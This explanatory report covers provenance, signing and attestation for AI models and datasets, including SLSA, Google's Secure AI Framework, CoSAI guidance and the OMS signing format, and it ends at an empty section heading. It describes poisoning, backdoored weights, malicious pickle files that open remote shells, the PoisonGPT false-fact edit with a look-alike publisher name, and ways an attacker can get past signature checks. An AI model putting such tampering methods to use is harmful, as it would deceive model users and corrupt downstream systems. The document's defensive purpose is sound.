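# Provenance and Attestation for AI Models and Training Data

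## What an AI system is built from, and how its parts can be vouched for

An AI system is software whose behaviour comes largely from a model, which is one or more files of numbers that a training process has adjusted to fit data. Hardly any organisation makes every part itself. A company may take a dataset from a university, a pretrained model from a laboratory it has never dealt with and its training code from public libraries, and the finished model contains no readable record of any of them. Engineers call this sequence of steps and suppliers a supply chain. To document it, they have borrowed two kinds of record from ordinary software security, and both describe artifacts. An artifact is any stored data that development uses or produces, such as a dataset, a code library or a model file. Provenance is a record of what went into an artifact, which process produced it and who ran that process.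 An attestation is a signed claim about an identified artifact.

Attackers have already exploited gaps in this chain. In 2023 and early 2024, several freely shared models turned out to carry hostile code, according to *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), a white paper for Google's Secure AI Framework. In February 2024, researchers disclosed roughly one hundred such models hosted on the website Hugging Face, according to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026). Each could run its code on any machine that loaded it.

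### From dataset to application

Chaudhuri and colleagues give the example of a developer who retrains a general image-recognition model on a small set of medical scans so that it detects abnormalities in X-rays. Suppose a laboratory makes the general model and a medical software company adapts it.

The process starts with the photographs, which thousands of people took. A crawler gathered them from websites, a dataset publisher put the collection online, and the laboratory copied it into its own storage. Anyone who can alter the files before or during the copying can plant examples that change what the model learns, an attack that security researchers call poisoning.

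Then the laboratory cleans the data. It removes duplicates, fills in missing fields from another dataset, rescales some values and rotates images to create more examples. It may add synthetic images from a different model, which makes that model's developer a supplier too. Contractors or a program label the data, and a malicious contractor or a bug in the program can introduce wrong labels. Each operation produces a dataset that differs from the one the laboratory downloaded. Chaudhuri and colleagues call the record of these operations and the resulting models "lineage". They use "provenance" for a wider record that also covers the infrastructure and the cryptographic signatures on inputs and outputs.

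The laboratory trains the model with a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, a large library that spreads the arithmetic over many specialised chips. The laboratory's engineers write the code for the model's architecture, and the framework then adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, until the predictions come close to the labels. The job periodically saves the weights to a file called a checkpoint, so that a crash does not force the run to start over. A language model would involve another group of suppliers, the people who rate its answers during training, because their ratings are used to adjust the weights. When training ends, an engineer converts the last checkpoint into a format for distribution. The choice of format affects security because files in Python's pickle format can run arbitrary code when loaded. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend the SafeTensors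 library instead.

The laboratory uploads the result to a hub, a service such as Hugging Face that stores and distributes models. Different people may train and upload a model, so Chaudhuri and colleagues separate the trainer, the identity that starts the training job, from the publisher, the identity that puts the model on the hub. They also allow for a trainer who distrusts both the publisher and the storage in between.

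The medical company downloads the model and fine-tunes it by freezing most of the weights and retraining those in the last few computations on scans from hospitals. The result is a second model, whose parents are the laboratory's model and the hospitals' scans. The company may also quantize it (convert the weights to lower precision so that the model runs on smaller hardware). An application developer then builds it into the program that a radiologist uses. The radiologist's employer probably has a contract only with the application developer.

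### Training as a kind of build

In ordinary software, a developer writes source code, a build turns that code and its dependencies into a package, a repository distributes the package, and another developer downloads it. Chaudhuri and colleagues map AI development onto these steps almost term for term. Training is the build, the framework, architecture code and datasets are its sources and dependencies, and the model is the package. Data cleaning is also a build, and the cleaned dataset is its package.

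The mapping is useful because software engineers have spent years on two problems that AI developers also face. The first is finding everything that depends on a faulty part. When a flaw turned up in Log4j, a Java logging library, some programs contained the library as many as twelve layers down in their dependencies, and their owners struggled to patch it. The second is tampering. In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, intruders planted a Trojan horse in the update process of a network product, which opened back doors into thousands of companies and the US government. A laboratory that discovers a break-in on its training platform faces both problems, since it has to work out which models the intruders could have altered and which later models descend from them.

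The mapping also fails in places, such as versioning. Source code is kept in version control, which preserves every past state, but most datasets have nothing as robust. A team may clean, copy or extend a dataset without giving it a new version number. An outside source can also change without notice. For example, a vendor may revise its cleaning procedure, or a crawling service may change how it removes duplicates, so that the next download differs from the last. Some tools can pin a dataset to a fixed snapshot (Cesarano and Monperrus name DVC and lakeFS), so this weakness comes more from habit and the size of the data than from any technical obstacle.

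Human review is harder to apply to training data than to code. Many software firms have a second engineer read each change before it enters the code, but nobody can read billions of examples after every round of cleaning. Software builds usually follow a fixed script on a central server, while training often proceeds by ad hoc steps across several systems, with no central configuration that lists them. Because training runs are long and expensive, many training libraries also let engineers "sideload" new data or code into a job in progress, so an inventory of inputs made when training starts may be wrong by the time it ends.

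Software and AI models differ most in their finished products. A skilled analyst can take a compiled program apart and work out what it does. With model weights, an analyst can do little more than feed the model inputs and observe the outputs, and any test covers only a small fraction of the possible inputs. If a software build is reproducible, an independent party can also rebuild the package from source and check that it matches bit for bit. Outsiders cannot check a model this way, because two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines generally give different weights. Cesarano and Monperrus trace this to chips that schedule operations in varying order and to rounding, which makes the sum of the same numbers depend on the order of addition. The differences compound over millions of steps, so a mismatch between two runs is not evidence of tampering.

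They conclude that the record made during training is the only authoritative account of how a checkpoint was produced. Provenance is therefore one of several ways to check a compiled program, but there are few other ways to check a trained model. Format conversion and similar steps are an exception, since they typically give identical output each time and anyone with the input file can repeat them.

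### The size of the stack

The software around the model is large as well. Cesarano and Monperrus, of KTH Royal Institute of Technology, measured it on a reference stack of open-source projects. They listed the functional roles in an AI system, such as training orchestrator, vector store and model registry, and used a large language model to help find candidates for each. They kept only the 48 projects whose use in production they could confirm from a primary source. These projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, and indirect dependencies bring the total to 11,508 packages. The projects an operator chooses contain 82.6 million lines of code, and the packages they bring in contain another 309 million, nearly four times as many, for a total of roughly 392 million.

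The stack is a composite that fills every role at once, so a simpler product would need less code. But the count leaves out datasets and weights, the indirect dependencies of C and C++ components, and graphics drivers and other software that programs load only when they run. The distribution of the lines may be more informative than the total, since some 51 million of the 82.6 million belong to shared infrastructure, such as container and monitoring software, that data pipelines, training and serving all rely on. Early in 2026 attackers used a compromised dependency in the build pipeline of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, to publish a release that stole cloud credentials from its users.

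### From a hash to an attestation

No consumer can inspect all of this, so the practical alternative is for each supplier to vouch for its own part in a form that a machine can check.

The simplest tool is a hash, or digest, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. With the common algorithm SHA-256, a file that contains only the word "hello" has a 64-character digest that starts 2cf24dba. Capitalising the first letter changes a single bit of the file, and the digest then starts 185f8db3. The digest of a model of several hundred gigabytes is the same length. If the medical company knows the digest of the laboratory's model, it can compare it with the digest of its own download. But an attacker who can replace the model on the hub can probably replace the digest on the same page.

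To guard against this, the laboratory signs the digest. It holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. A signing algorithm combines the private key with the digest to produce a short string, called the signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge it without the private key. An attacker can swap the file and recompute the digest, but cannot sign the new digest as the laboratory.

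According to *Software attestations*, a page from SLSA, the project that grades how trustworthy software builds and their records are, a bare signature implies a single bit of information, and the signer and verifier have to agree on what it means. The laboratory's signature might mean that it made the model, or that it considers the model fit for research on patients, and the laboratory would need a separate set of keys for each additional meaning. In an attestation, the signer writes out the claim, including the file's digest, and signs that text, so the signature only has to identify who made the statement.

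SLSA recommends a format from in-toto, an open project under the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. The in-toto *Statement layer specification* defines a statement with four fields, which the laboratory in the example might fill in as follows.

| Field | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `_type` | Version of the statement format | in-toto Statement, version 1 |
| `subject` | Digest of each artifact in question, with an optional name | `image-base.safetensors` and its SHA-256 digest |
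| `predicateType` | Kind of claim, which fixes how to read the next field | Training record |
| `predicate` | The claim itself | Job number, framework version, digests of two datasets |

Software matches the subject purely by digest, so an attestation still applies to a model file that has been renamed, but not to one in which even a single weight has changed. A statement may list digests under several algorithms, and a match on any one of them is enough, so producer and consumer must agree beforehand on which algorithms they accept. The claim can also point to other artifacts. If the two datasets have their own attestations, a program can follow the links from the model back to the data, and then to any artifacts those attestations point to.

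The statement is carried in an envelope, for which SLSA recommends the Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE) format. *DSSE Envelope* (2024) defines three fields: the payload (here the in-toto statement, in a text encoding), the payload type and a list of signatures. The list allows an auditor to sign the same statement as the laboratory. According to the documentation of *package dsse*, a software library for the format, the signer joins the string `DSSEv1`, the length of the payload type, the payload type, the length of the payload and the payload itself, separated by spaces, and signs the result. Google Cloud documentation gives the type for in-toto statements as `application/vnd.in-toto+json`, which has 28 characters, so the signed bytes begin `DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json`. Because the signature covers the payload type, an attacker cannot pass off a genuine message of one type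 as another.

### Three kinds of claim

The format does not specify what a supplier should claim. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, sorts claims into three kinds in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). Each kind of claim ends with the words "as attested by identity A".

An integrity claim has the form "model X has been generated with this digest". It lets the medical company check that the file on its disk is the one A signed, but not what happened before A signed it. A provenance claim states which process and inputs produced model X, for example a given training procedure and two given datasets. A property claim states that "model X has property P", and CoSAI's example is a benchmark score. Software suppliers already make integrity and provenance claims. CoSAI adds property claims because machine-learning systems are so complex that users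 need help understanding how they behave.

The same cryptography protects all these claims, but some are much harder for outsiders to check than others. Anyone with the file can recompute its digest. Checking a benchmark score takes more work, but someone with the weights, the test set and the settings can rerun the test and should get about the same number. A provenance claim about training cannot be checked this way, because nobody can repeat the run exactly and the weights contain no list of what went into them. Some property claims are also harder to check than a benchmark score. For example, a search that finds no backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only on a chosen trigger) does not confirm that the model has none.

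CoSAI acknowledges that signing alone does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. But it claims too much when it describes producers who sign as "immune to claims of negligence or liability". A signature that ties a laboratory to a defective model would, if anything, make it easier to hold the laboratory responsible.

### Deciding whom to trust

CoSAI recommends that consumers treat such statements under what it calls the claimant model. The medical company first decides whose claims it will accept, and on which subjects, before it checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the company treats the content as that party's claim and acts on it. If the claim later proves false, the company lowers its trust in that party.

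The order matters because anyone can create a key and sign with it. Chaudhuri and colleagues cite a demonstration in which someone altered a popular model to spread misinformation and uploaded it under a legitimate-looking name. The same person could have added a valid signature to the copy. A program would accept that copy if it checked only whether the signature was valid, but would reject it if it first looked for the laboratory's identity. CoSAI writes that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model on its way to the consumer. This seems right for consumers who know which identity to expect and run the check.

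The idea comes from Google's work on public logs of signed statements, and the original version has more roles. Trillian's *Claimant Model*, a document from an open-source project for such logs, describes a claimant who makes a claim, a believer who acts on it, a verifier who can find out whether it is true, and an arbiter who deals with false claims. In its example of website certificates, a certificate authority claims to have a domain owner's authorisation, and the browser relies on that claim. Only the domain owner can tell whether the claim is true, and the browser vendor can remove a dishonest authority from its list. The document requires that every claim be falsifiable. The believer may act at once and leave the checking for later, or wait for the verifier if an error would do too much harm.

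CoSAI's shorter version keeps the withdrawal of trust but makes nobody responsible for discovering false claims, although it notes that hubs may validate claims independently. Google TrustFabric's *A guide to applying the Claimant Model* shows why this matters with a worked example. A phone maker signs a short record for each software update, with a hash and a version number. By signing, it claims that the hash belongs to a genuine release, that the version number is unique, and that the update works and has no known attack vectors. Its own security team can verify the hash and the version number, but an outside security company has to look for malware. If thieves steal the signing key, they can sign a malicious update, and the phones will install it unless somebody compares the published records with the list of real releases and acts on the discrepancy. An independent evaluator could check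 the X-ray model's benchmark score, but the laboratory that made the claim about its training data may well be the only party with the logs needed to check that list.

A valid signature establishes who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since. As Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out in *Agentic process evidence*, it does not establish that the claims are true or that the signer included every relevant fact. A laboratory can sign a list of datasets that is deliberately false, or one that unintentionally omits a batch someone added halfway through the run. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who takes over a legitimate training cluster and produces a backdoored model with a complete and valid chain of attestations. A laboratory that ran ten evaluations can also truthfully attest to the best result without disclosing the other nine.

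## Google's Secure AI Framework and its supply-chain programme

Google did much of the early work on signed records for AI models, and it presents that work as part of its Secure AI Framework (SAIF). SAIF is a general set of principles for protecting AI systems from attack, and only its supply-chain strand covers signatures, provenance and attestations.

Google released the framework on 8 June 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google releases Secure AI Framework to help companies protect AI models* (2023). In the announcement, Google called it a "conceptual framework" and gave it six elements:

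1. Extend existing security foundations to AI. For example, programmers already clean user input to stop attackers from smuggling commands into a database, and a similar habit can help against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads.
2. Bring AI into threat detection and response, for instance by watching a system's inputs and outputs for anomalies.
3. Automate defences, since attackers will probably use AI too.
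4. Apply the same controls across all the platforms on which an organisation builds AI.
5. Test those controls constantly and adjust them after incidents.
6. Assess risk across the whole business process in which the AI system operates, including the lineage of its data.

None of the six descriptions mentions signatures or attestations. Of the four threats listed in the announcement, provenance helps mainly against the poisoning of training data. It does little against prompt injection, extraction of confidential training data or theft of the model. Signing a model, for example, does not prevent a thief from copying it.

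### The 2023 proposal

In October 2023 Google placed supply-chain security under SAIF's first element and proposed that model developers adopt two existing tools, Sigstore and SLSA. Sigstore is a free service that lets developers sign files with an identity they already have, such as a login, so they don't have to guard a secret key for years. Its signature would assure users that they had the exact model its trainer uploaded. SLSA sets out how a build platform should resist tampering and produce signed provenance. It would address problems that arise before the upload, such as a break-in on the training system.

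Google argued that SLSA needed no special extensions for machine learning, because training is a kind of build. But it acknowledged that SLSA needed more work to describe datasets and pretrained models as dependencies. This concession is significant because those inputs largely determine how a model behaves.

The proposal was also easiest to follow for small models. Developers could already run a training step on build services that issue SLSA provenance, such as GitHub Actions and Google Cloud Build, but only if the step did not need GPUs or TPUs, the specialised chips used to train large models. Google released signing tools together with experimental provenance support for smaller models.

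The white paper by Chaudhuri and colleagues followed in April 2024. It builds on a control that Google had used on ordinary software for about a decade.

### Binary Authorization for Borg

Borg, the system that starts and manages programs on Google's machines, launches more than four billion containers a week, according to Lees and Chuvakin's *How Google Does It* (2025). A container packages a program with what it needs to run. Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) checks whether a program may start. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes how BAB worked as of May 2024.

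When an engineer wants to change a program that handles users' email, she submits the change to Google's central code repository, where at least one other engineer must approve it. The build system then compiles the code in a locked-down environment, separate from the employees who request builds. It issues provenance, a signed certificate that lists the sources, the dependencies, the build settings and the hashes of the resulting files. A build can run arbitrary code, so Google hardened the system to stop one build from influencing another or corrupting the provenance.

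The finished program goes into a container, and a configuration file specifies how Borg should run it. The program runs under a service identity, an account that belongs to the application rather than to a person. Access to the email depends on this identity, and only the staff responsible for the service can start programs under it.

The owners of each service write a policy for its identity, and any edit to the policy must itself go through review. By default, the policy has three requirements:

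- Provenance must link the program to human-readable source code, which Google keeps for at least 18 months.
- The source code must come from a specified location in the repository, which generally means that someone has reviewed it.
- The configuration must have gone through the same review and submission as the code.

When someone asks Borg to start the program, Borg's central controller checks it against the policy. If the program passes, the controller issues a cryptographic certificate that the program can use to prove its identity to other services. If it fails, Borg does not start it, even if the person who asked is authorized to deploy programs for that service.

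The arrangement makes most sense if the engineer is dishonest and wants to copy the email. She could compile her own version on her workstation, but it would have no provenance from the build system. If she altered the approved program after the build, its hash would no longer match. She could instead change a setting so that the program writes its output somewhere else, but the setting needs review as well. There is an emergency override so that staff can repair an outage quickly. If she used it, BAB would record a snapshot of the code and her stated reason, and would alert the central security team. A further check runs at least once a day and notifies the owners of any running program that breaks the current policy.

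Google (2019) described BAB as one of several technologies for reducing insider risk. Chaudhuri and colleagues explain that members of a team know and trust one another, but tampering with code or data becomes more likely as an organisation grows. An outsider who takes over an employee's workstation also gains that employee's access. BAB therefore aims to stop any one person from making an unapproved change to running code. An engineer who conspires with a reviewer could still get a harmful change through.

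Two exceptions matter for AI. The first is code from outside Google. When Google imports it, Google checks that the change is appropriate, but Google Cloud acknowledges that it often lacks the same review controls over every change the external developers make. This is a large exception for anyone building AI, because the reference stack that Cesarano and Monperrus measured consists of open-source projects and the packages they depend on. The second exception is the iterative development of machine-learning code, which is poorly suited to human review before deployment. Google Cloud writes that "alternative controls" compensate but does not describe them.

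### Binding a model to the account that trained it

In April 2024 Google was extending this scheme to models. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, signed provenance would tie each model to the service account that trained it, and Google would check that all its models were signed with the expected keys.

Suppose the email program uses a model to filter spam, and an insider with access to storage overwrites some of the model's weights so that certain messages get through. The altered file no longer matches the signed digest, and the insider cannot sign it as the training account, so the check exposes the change.

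This protection covers the model only after the account signs it. If the insider adds mislabelled messages to the training data, the correct account trains the model on them and signs the result, and the check passes. For ordinary software, BAB addresses the equivalent attack because a second engineer has read the source code and the provenance identifies that code. Google's model provenance did not yet include a comparable record of the training data. The company was exploring whether it could reconstruct one from its storage systems' logs of who reads which files.

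Chaudhuri and colleagues consider provenance useful for supply-chain protection only if a trusted builder generates it during the build, in an isolated environment, and signs it. They also admit that long, costly training runs are hard to isolate. So the planned scheme gave models the final part of BAB, the check on the finished product, while much of the earlier parts was still at the research stage.

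### Six risks and the claim to cover them

Chaudhuri and colleagues summarise the dangers to a model as six risks. The table shows how each one relates to signatures, provenance and Google's catalogue of datasets and models.

| Risk | How the controls help | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone poisons the data, deliberately or by accident, during collection or cleaning | They identify the models that used it | Finding the bad examples |
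| Attackers break into the training platform | They identify the models that the platform produced | False records that the platform signs after the break-in |
| A training library has a flaw or a backdoor, for instance in the code that saves or quantizes models | They identify the models that used that version | Finding the flaw |
| Human raters or automated tests introduce wrong or malicious judgements | They can show where the judgements came from | Telling honest judgements from dishonest ones |
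| Attackers take over a model hub and alter models or datasets | They expose any change to a signed model | Changes to datasets that nobody has signed |
| A developer receives a different model from the one expected, and it is poorly trained or tested | They expose the substitution | Whether the expected model is any better |

The white paper claims that "BAB and SLSA address nearly every risk discussed in this paper" and that data cataloguing covers the rest. This is too strong unless "address" includes helping to clean up afterwards. The claim holds for a tampered hub, at least for signed models. For the first four risks, the controls mostly help an investigator after somebody has discovered the problem by other means. This is still valuable, since a company that knows which ten of its models used a poisoned dataset need not retrain a hundred.

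Other parts of the white paper also weaken the claim. For outside data that arrives already poisoned, Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend early cleaning, which is separate from BAB, SLSA and cataloguing. They list as open questions how to stop training jobs from consuming untrusted sources and how to prevent tampering with provenance before it is signed. They also note that evaluations of finished models had no security guarantees at the time, so users had to trust the evaluator.

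The paper leaves confidentiality, privacy and the quality of a model's behaviour to other papers. It also says that data provenance did not, at the time, convey the integrity of the data. Google could record that a model had trained on a certain dataset, but the record did not show that the dataset had stayed the same since a known party approved it. The catalogue stored a hash for each dataset, but Google was still investigating how to sign the datasets themselves. Without a signature, an insider able to edit both the data and the catalogue entry could change the data and update the hash to match. Some data has no fixed version to sign. The paper gives the example of anonymised search logs, which grow continuously and may need a more specialised approach.

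### The handover to OpenSSF and CoSAI

Google has moved much of this work into industry bodies. It published the ideas behind BAB as SLSA in 2021 and soon donated SLSA to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a cross-industry group. OpenSSF also hosts the model-signing software.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) followed in July 2024. In *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* (2024), Adkins and Venables, two Google security executives, presented it as the forum the company needed to put SAIF into practice. Its founding members included Google's competitors Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The first of its three original workstreams covered the supply chain and was meant to build on SLSA and give guidance on evaluating provenance. The other two covered preparing for cyberattacks and governing security risk, and CoSAI has since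 added a fourth, on the design of AI agents. According to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025), CoSAI had more than 40 industry partners by November 2025, and Google had donated SAIF to it.

In the supply-chain work, OpenSSF maintains software and specifications, while CoSAI publishes guidance on how to use them. The two are not independent, because Mihai Maruseac co-wrote Google's white paper, leads the OpenSSF working group behind the signing software and was an editor of the paper in which CoSAI recommends that project's format. CoSAI gives technical reasons for the recommendation, and contributors from companies such as IBM, Dell and Trend Micro worked on the paper. Even so, the recommendation carries less weight than one from people with no part in the project would.

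CoSAI also defines security narrowly. Its stated scope excludes fairness, bias, hallucinations and safety, much as the white paper excluded the quality of a model's behaviour.

The first stable version of the signing software appeared on 4 April 2025. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) describes a library and command-line tool that can sign models of any format or size, with Sigstore or with conventional keys. Google developed it with the chip maker NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. Google wrote that developers could prevent most of the compromises in its supply-chain diagram by signing models during training and verifying them before every use. This protection assumed that the training infrastructure was not compromised, so it does not cover the second of the white paper's six risks.

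### What became of the 2024 plans

The white paper announced several further steps. Maruseac, by then at OpenAI, gave the latest account of them in OpenSSF's podcast interview *Signing the Future* (July 2026).

| Plan in April 2024 | Position as of July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sign models when developers upload them to a hub | In use at NVIDIA and, by Maruseac's account, at Kaggle |
| Sign and verify models inside training frameworks | Still planned |
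| Sign datasets | Still planned |
| Produce SLSA provenance for models outside Google | Under study, after the experimental support of 2023 |
| Sign the provenance of Google's own models | Under way in 2024, with no later public status established here |

Hubs have made the most progress. CoSAI reports that NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. According to Maruseac, Kaggle's upload library generates a signature automatically and Kaggle's servers verify it. IBM and Cohere have also adopted model signing, according to OpenSSF's draft quarterly report, *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026). All of these accounts come from people involved in the project.

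Building signature checks into frameworks such as PyTorch and JAX would reach more people, because a framework could refuse to load a model whose signature failed even if the user never thought to check it. In July 2026, Maruseac still described this as a future possibility.

The delay over datasets is harder to explain. The abstract for *From Model to Trust*, a talk at SciPy in July 2025, presented the signing method as already extended to datasets, but a year later Maruseac listed dataset signing among the project's goals. The programming seems simple, since the library treats a model as a directory of files and would need little more than a new label to sign a directory of data. The harder part may be deciding what a dataset signature should cover. The white paper had left open whether datasets needed signatures and what extra information SLSA would have to record about them.

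The slow progress of SLSA provenance for models is easier to explain. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, strong provenance must come from an environment that the person who starts the training does not control. This requires standard, reusable training systems that work with specialised chips. In September 2025 CoSAI still expected support for signed provenance in "future releases" of the signing library. A few months later OpenSSF reported that a new group on end-to-end provenance was studying how SLSA could apply to the long chains of steps behind a model.

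The signature format has been another obstacle. Each file can hold only one kind of statement, so a model with a long history could come with tens of signature files. Maruseac said the project must settle on a single file for all of them before it can release version 2.

It is less clear whether Google has finished signing its own AI models. Lees and Chuvakin's November 2025 account of Binary Authorization covers containers and does not mention AI models.

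CoSAI grades adoption on three levels. The first uses a signature to tie a model's contents to its creator. The second uses linked signatures to connect the model to its parent models and other dependencies. At the third, an organisation applies automated rules to detailed development records to determine which models it may use. The signatures at NVIDIA and Kaggle are at the first level, while BAB has given Google something close to the third for its ordinary software.

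## Signing a model so that later changes show

A model signature lets a user check that the files on a disk are the ones a publisher released. CoSAI recommends the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues announced it as a standard in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* in June 2025, two months after the first stable version of the software.

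A model is usually a folder of files. For a language model, the folder typically holds one or more files of weights, a configuration file that describes the architecture, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the numbered pieces that the model works with. OMS signs the folder as a unit.

### From a folder to a signature

CoSAI describes the procedure in this order:

1. The signing program computes a hash of every file.
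2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, called the manifest.
3. It puts the manifest into canonical form, which is one fixed way of writing the same information. Without this step, two programs could list the same files in a different order or with different spacing, and a signature on one list would not fit the other.
4. It signs the manifest, using the in-toto statement and DSSE envelope described earlier.
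5. It saves the result in a separate file beside the model.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* calls the separate file a detached signature. Writing the signature into the model file itself would require a new method for every model format, and the number of formats keeps growing. The detached file also contains what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate.

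In the third step, the program can compute a root hash, a single digest that represents the whole manifest. Other records, such as a SLSA provenance statement, can then refer to a fifty-file model by one value.

### Three files and one altered byte

A toy model with three files shows how verification works. Each file contains one letter and nothing else, so anyone with a SHA-256 program can reproduce the hashes. After the laboratory signs the model, an attacker changes the letter in the tokenizer file from c to d. The table gives the first eight characters of each hash.

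| File | Letter when signed | Hash in the manifest | Letter on the user's disk | Hash the user computes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `model.safetensors` | a | ca978112 | a | ca978112 |
| `config.json` | b | 3e23e816 | b | 3e23e816 |
| `tokenizer.json` | c | 2e7d2c03 | d | 18ac3e73 |

The verifier first checks the signature on the manifest, which passes because the attacker has not touched the manifest. The verifier then hashes the files on the disk and compares them with the hashes listed in the manifest. The tokenizer's hash does not match, so the whole model fails verification. The user learns which file changed, but not what the change does or who made it.

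Suppose the attacker also edits the manifest and replaces 2e7d2c03 with 18ac3e73. All three files now match the manifest, but the signature check fails because the laboratory signed the original manifest. The attacker could still sign the new manifest with another key, or delete the signature file and hope that nobody checks for it. Cryptography alone does not prevent either attack, so the user also needs a rule about whose signature to accept and what to do when there is none.

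### Why the files share a signature

If the laboratory signed each file separately, an attacker could combine last year's tokenizer with this year's weights, and every signature would be valid. The user would also have to fetch and check a signature for each file.

The smaller files in a release need the same protection as the weights. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), a tokenizer can change how dangerous strings are split up, and a malicious adapter (a small set of extra weights) can change a model's behaviour while the original weights stay the same. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that depends on auxiliary files and on templates, the text an application wraps around a user's input. The attack gets past Sigstore when developers sign only part of the release, such as the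 weights. It fails if they sign the entire release and check it when the model runs, but public hubs rarely work this way because developers treat templates as code they can edit at any time. A developer who edits a signed template has to sign the new version.

There is only one signature, but the manifest keeps a separate hash for each file, so a computer can hash several files at once. When a hub offers the same weights in both SafeTensors and pickle format, the separate hashes also let a user check one version without downloading the other. The user still has to include the tokenizer and configuration in that check.

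Additional processor cores do not speed up SHA-256 on a single file, because each step uses the result of the previous one. For extremely large models, CoSAI suggests dividing the file into parts and hashing each part separately so that the cores can share the work. The signer and the verifier have to divide the file in the same way, because different divisions give different hashes.

### Sigstore and its alternatives

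A signature is useful only if the verifier can link the key to its owner. Sigstore does this through the signer's existing account, so signers don't have to guard a key for years.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a training job can sign a model. The job first obtains a token from an identity provider, a service that confirms which account somebody is using. It presents the token to Sigstore's certificate authority, which issues a certificate linking a signing key to the account. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log, and the job stores proof of the log entry with the model.

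By the time a user downloads the model, the certificate has expired. The user can still verify the signature, because the log entry is evidence that the signature was made while the certificate was valid.

A company that monitors the log can also detect misuse of its identity. If an insider with access to the right account gets a certificate and signs a model, the signature appears publicly in the log. Monitoring doesn't prevent the signing, so Sigstore goes too far when it claims that monitoring keeps a dishonest employee from passing off a new model as the company's own.

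The log does not show where a user got the model. As *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out, a developer can upload one signed file to two hubs and the signatures will be identical. This is convenient for most users, who can check a copy from any source. A company that wants its staff to use only one approved hub needs a separate control.

OMS also accepts conventional certificates and keys. Each method requires the verifier to know something in advance.

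| Method | What the verifier must know | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sigstore | The signer's account and identity provider | Somebody has to watch the log for signatures that the company did not intend |
| Certificate from a company or public authority | The authority's root certificate | The signer has to protect a long-lived private key |
| Self-signed certificate or plain key | That exact certificate or public key | The signer has to protect the private key and get the public one safely to every user |

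*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) notes that systems cut off from the internet need ordinary keys or certificates, because Sigstore verification has to reach public services. An organisation can instead run a private Sigstore service.

CoSAI cites the SolarWinds attack as an example of what can happen when signing keys leak. By most accounts, though, the intruders inserted their code during the build and SolarWinds itself then signed the result, so a short-lived key would not have prevented the attack.

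### Naming the expected signer

The OMS verification command for Sigstore takes the model, the signature file, the signer's identity and the identity provider. The user has to supply the last two. If an attacker signs an altered copy with a personal account, the hashes match, the certificate is genuine and the public log contains the entry, but verification fails because the account is not the one the user specified. The provider matters too, because different people may have the same account name with different providers.

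When a model is signed with a certificate, the user specifies whose signature to accept by choosing which root certificate to trust. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate from NVIDIA's NGC service, so an attacker who controlled that service could replace all three. Users would notice the change if they compared the new certificate with one from an earlier download or another source.

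### Malicious files and PoisonGPT

Two historical cases on Hugging Face show how much depends on the user's rule.

In February 2024, researchers at the security company JFrog disclosed roughly one hundred malicious models. Many developers were then sharing models as pickle files, which contain instructions for rebuilding an object. Those instructions can include a call to almost any function, so loading a pickle file can run code. One of the models opened a connection to a remote machine and gave whoever controlled that machine a command line on the victim's computer.

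A signature on such a model would have been valid if the person who planted the code had signed it. OMS checks whether the files have changed since they were signed, and these had not. A signature would help if an attacker broke into a known laboratory's account and replaced its model with a malicious file. The user's software would have to check the signature before loading the file, because loading it runs the code.

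A company that accepted only signers on an approved list would probably have rejected the hundred models, because they came from accounts it had no reason to approve. The list would have provided most of the protection, and signatures would have made it enforceable by preventing anyone else from using an approved name. CoSAI also gives the example of a policy that bans pickle files regardless of who signs them. This would have blocked the attack directly, although a model's folder may also contain ordinary program code that runs on loading. The *Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* recommends loading models in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what such code can reach.

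In a July 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers at the French company Mithril Security edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The edited model answered most other questions normally. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h".

OMS did not exist then, and users had no signature to check. If EleutherAI had signed the original model and a user had required a signature from EleutherAI, the check would have exposed the copy, because Mithril could not have signed as EleutherAI and the original signature would not have matched the edited weights.

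But Mithril could have signed the copy as "EleuterAI". A user who had misread the name on the web page might well have typed the same wrong name into the verification command, and the check would have passed. The user has to get the identity from a source other than the page that offers the model, such as the laboratory's own website or a list that the employer maintains. The check would then have failed, even if the user had overlooked the misspelling on the page.

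### Can a malicious hub still do harm?

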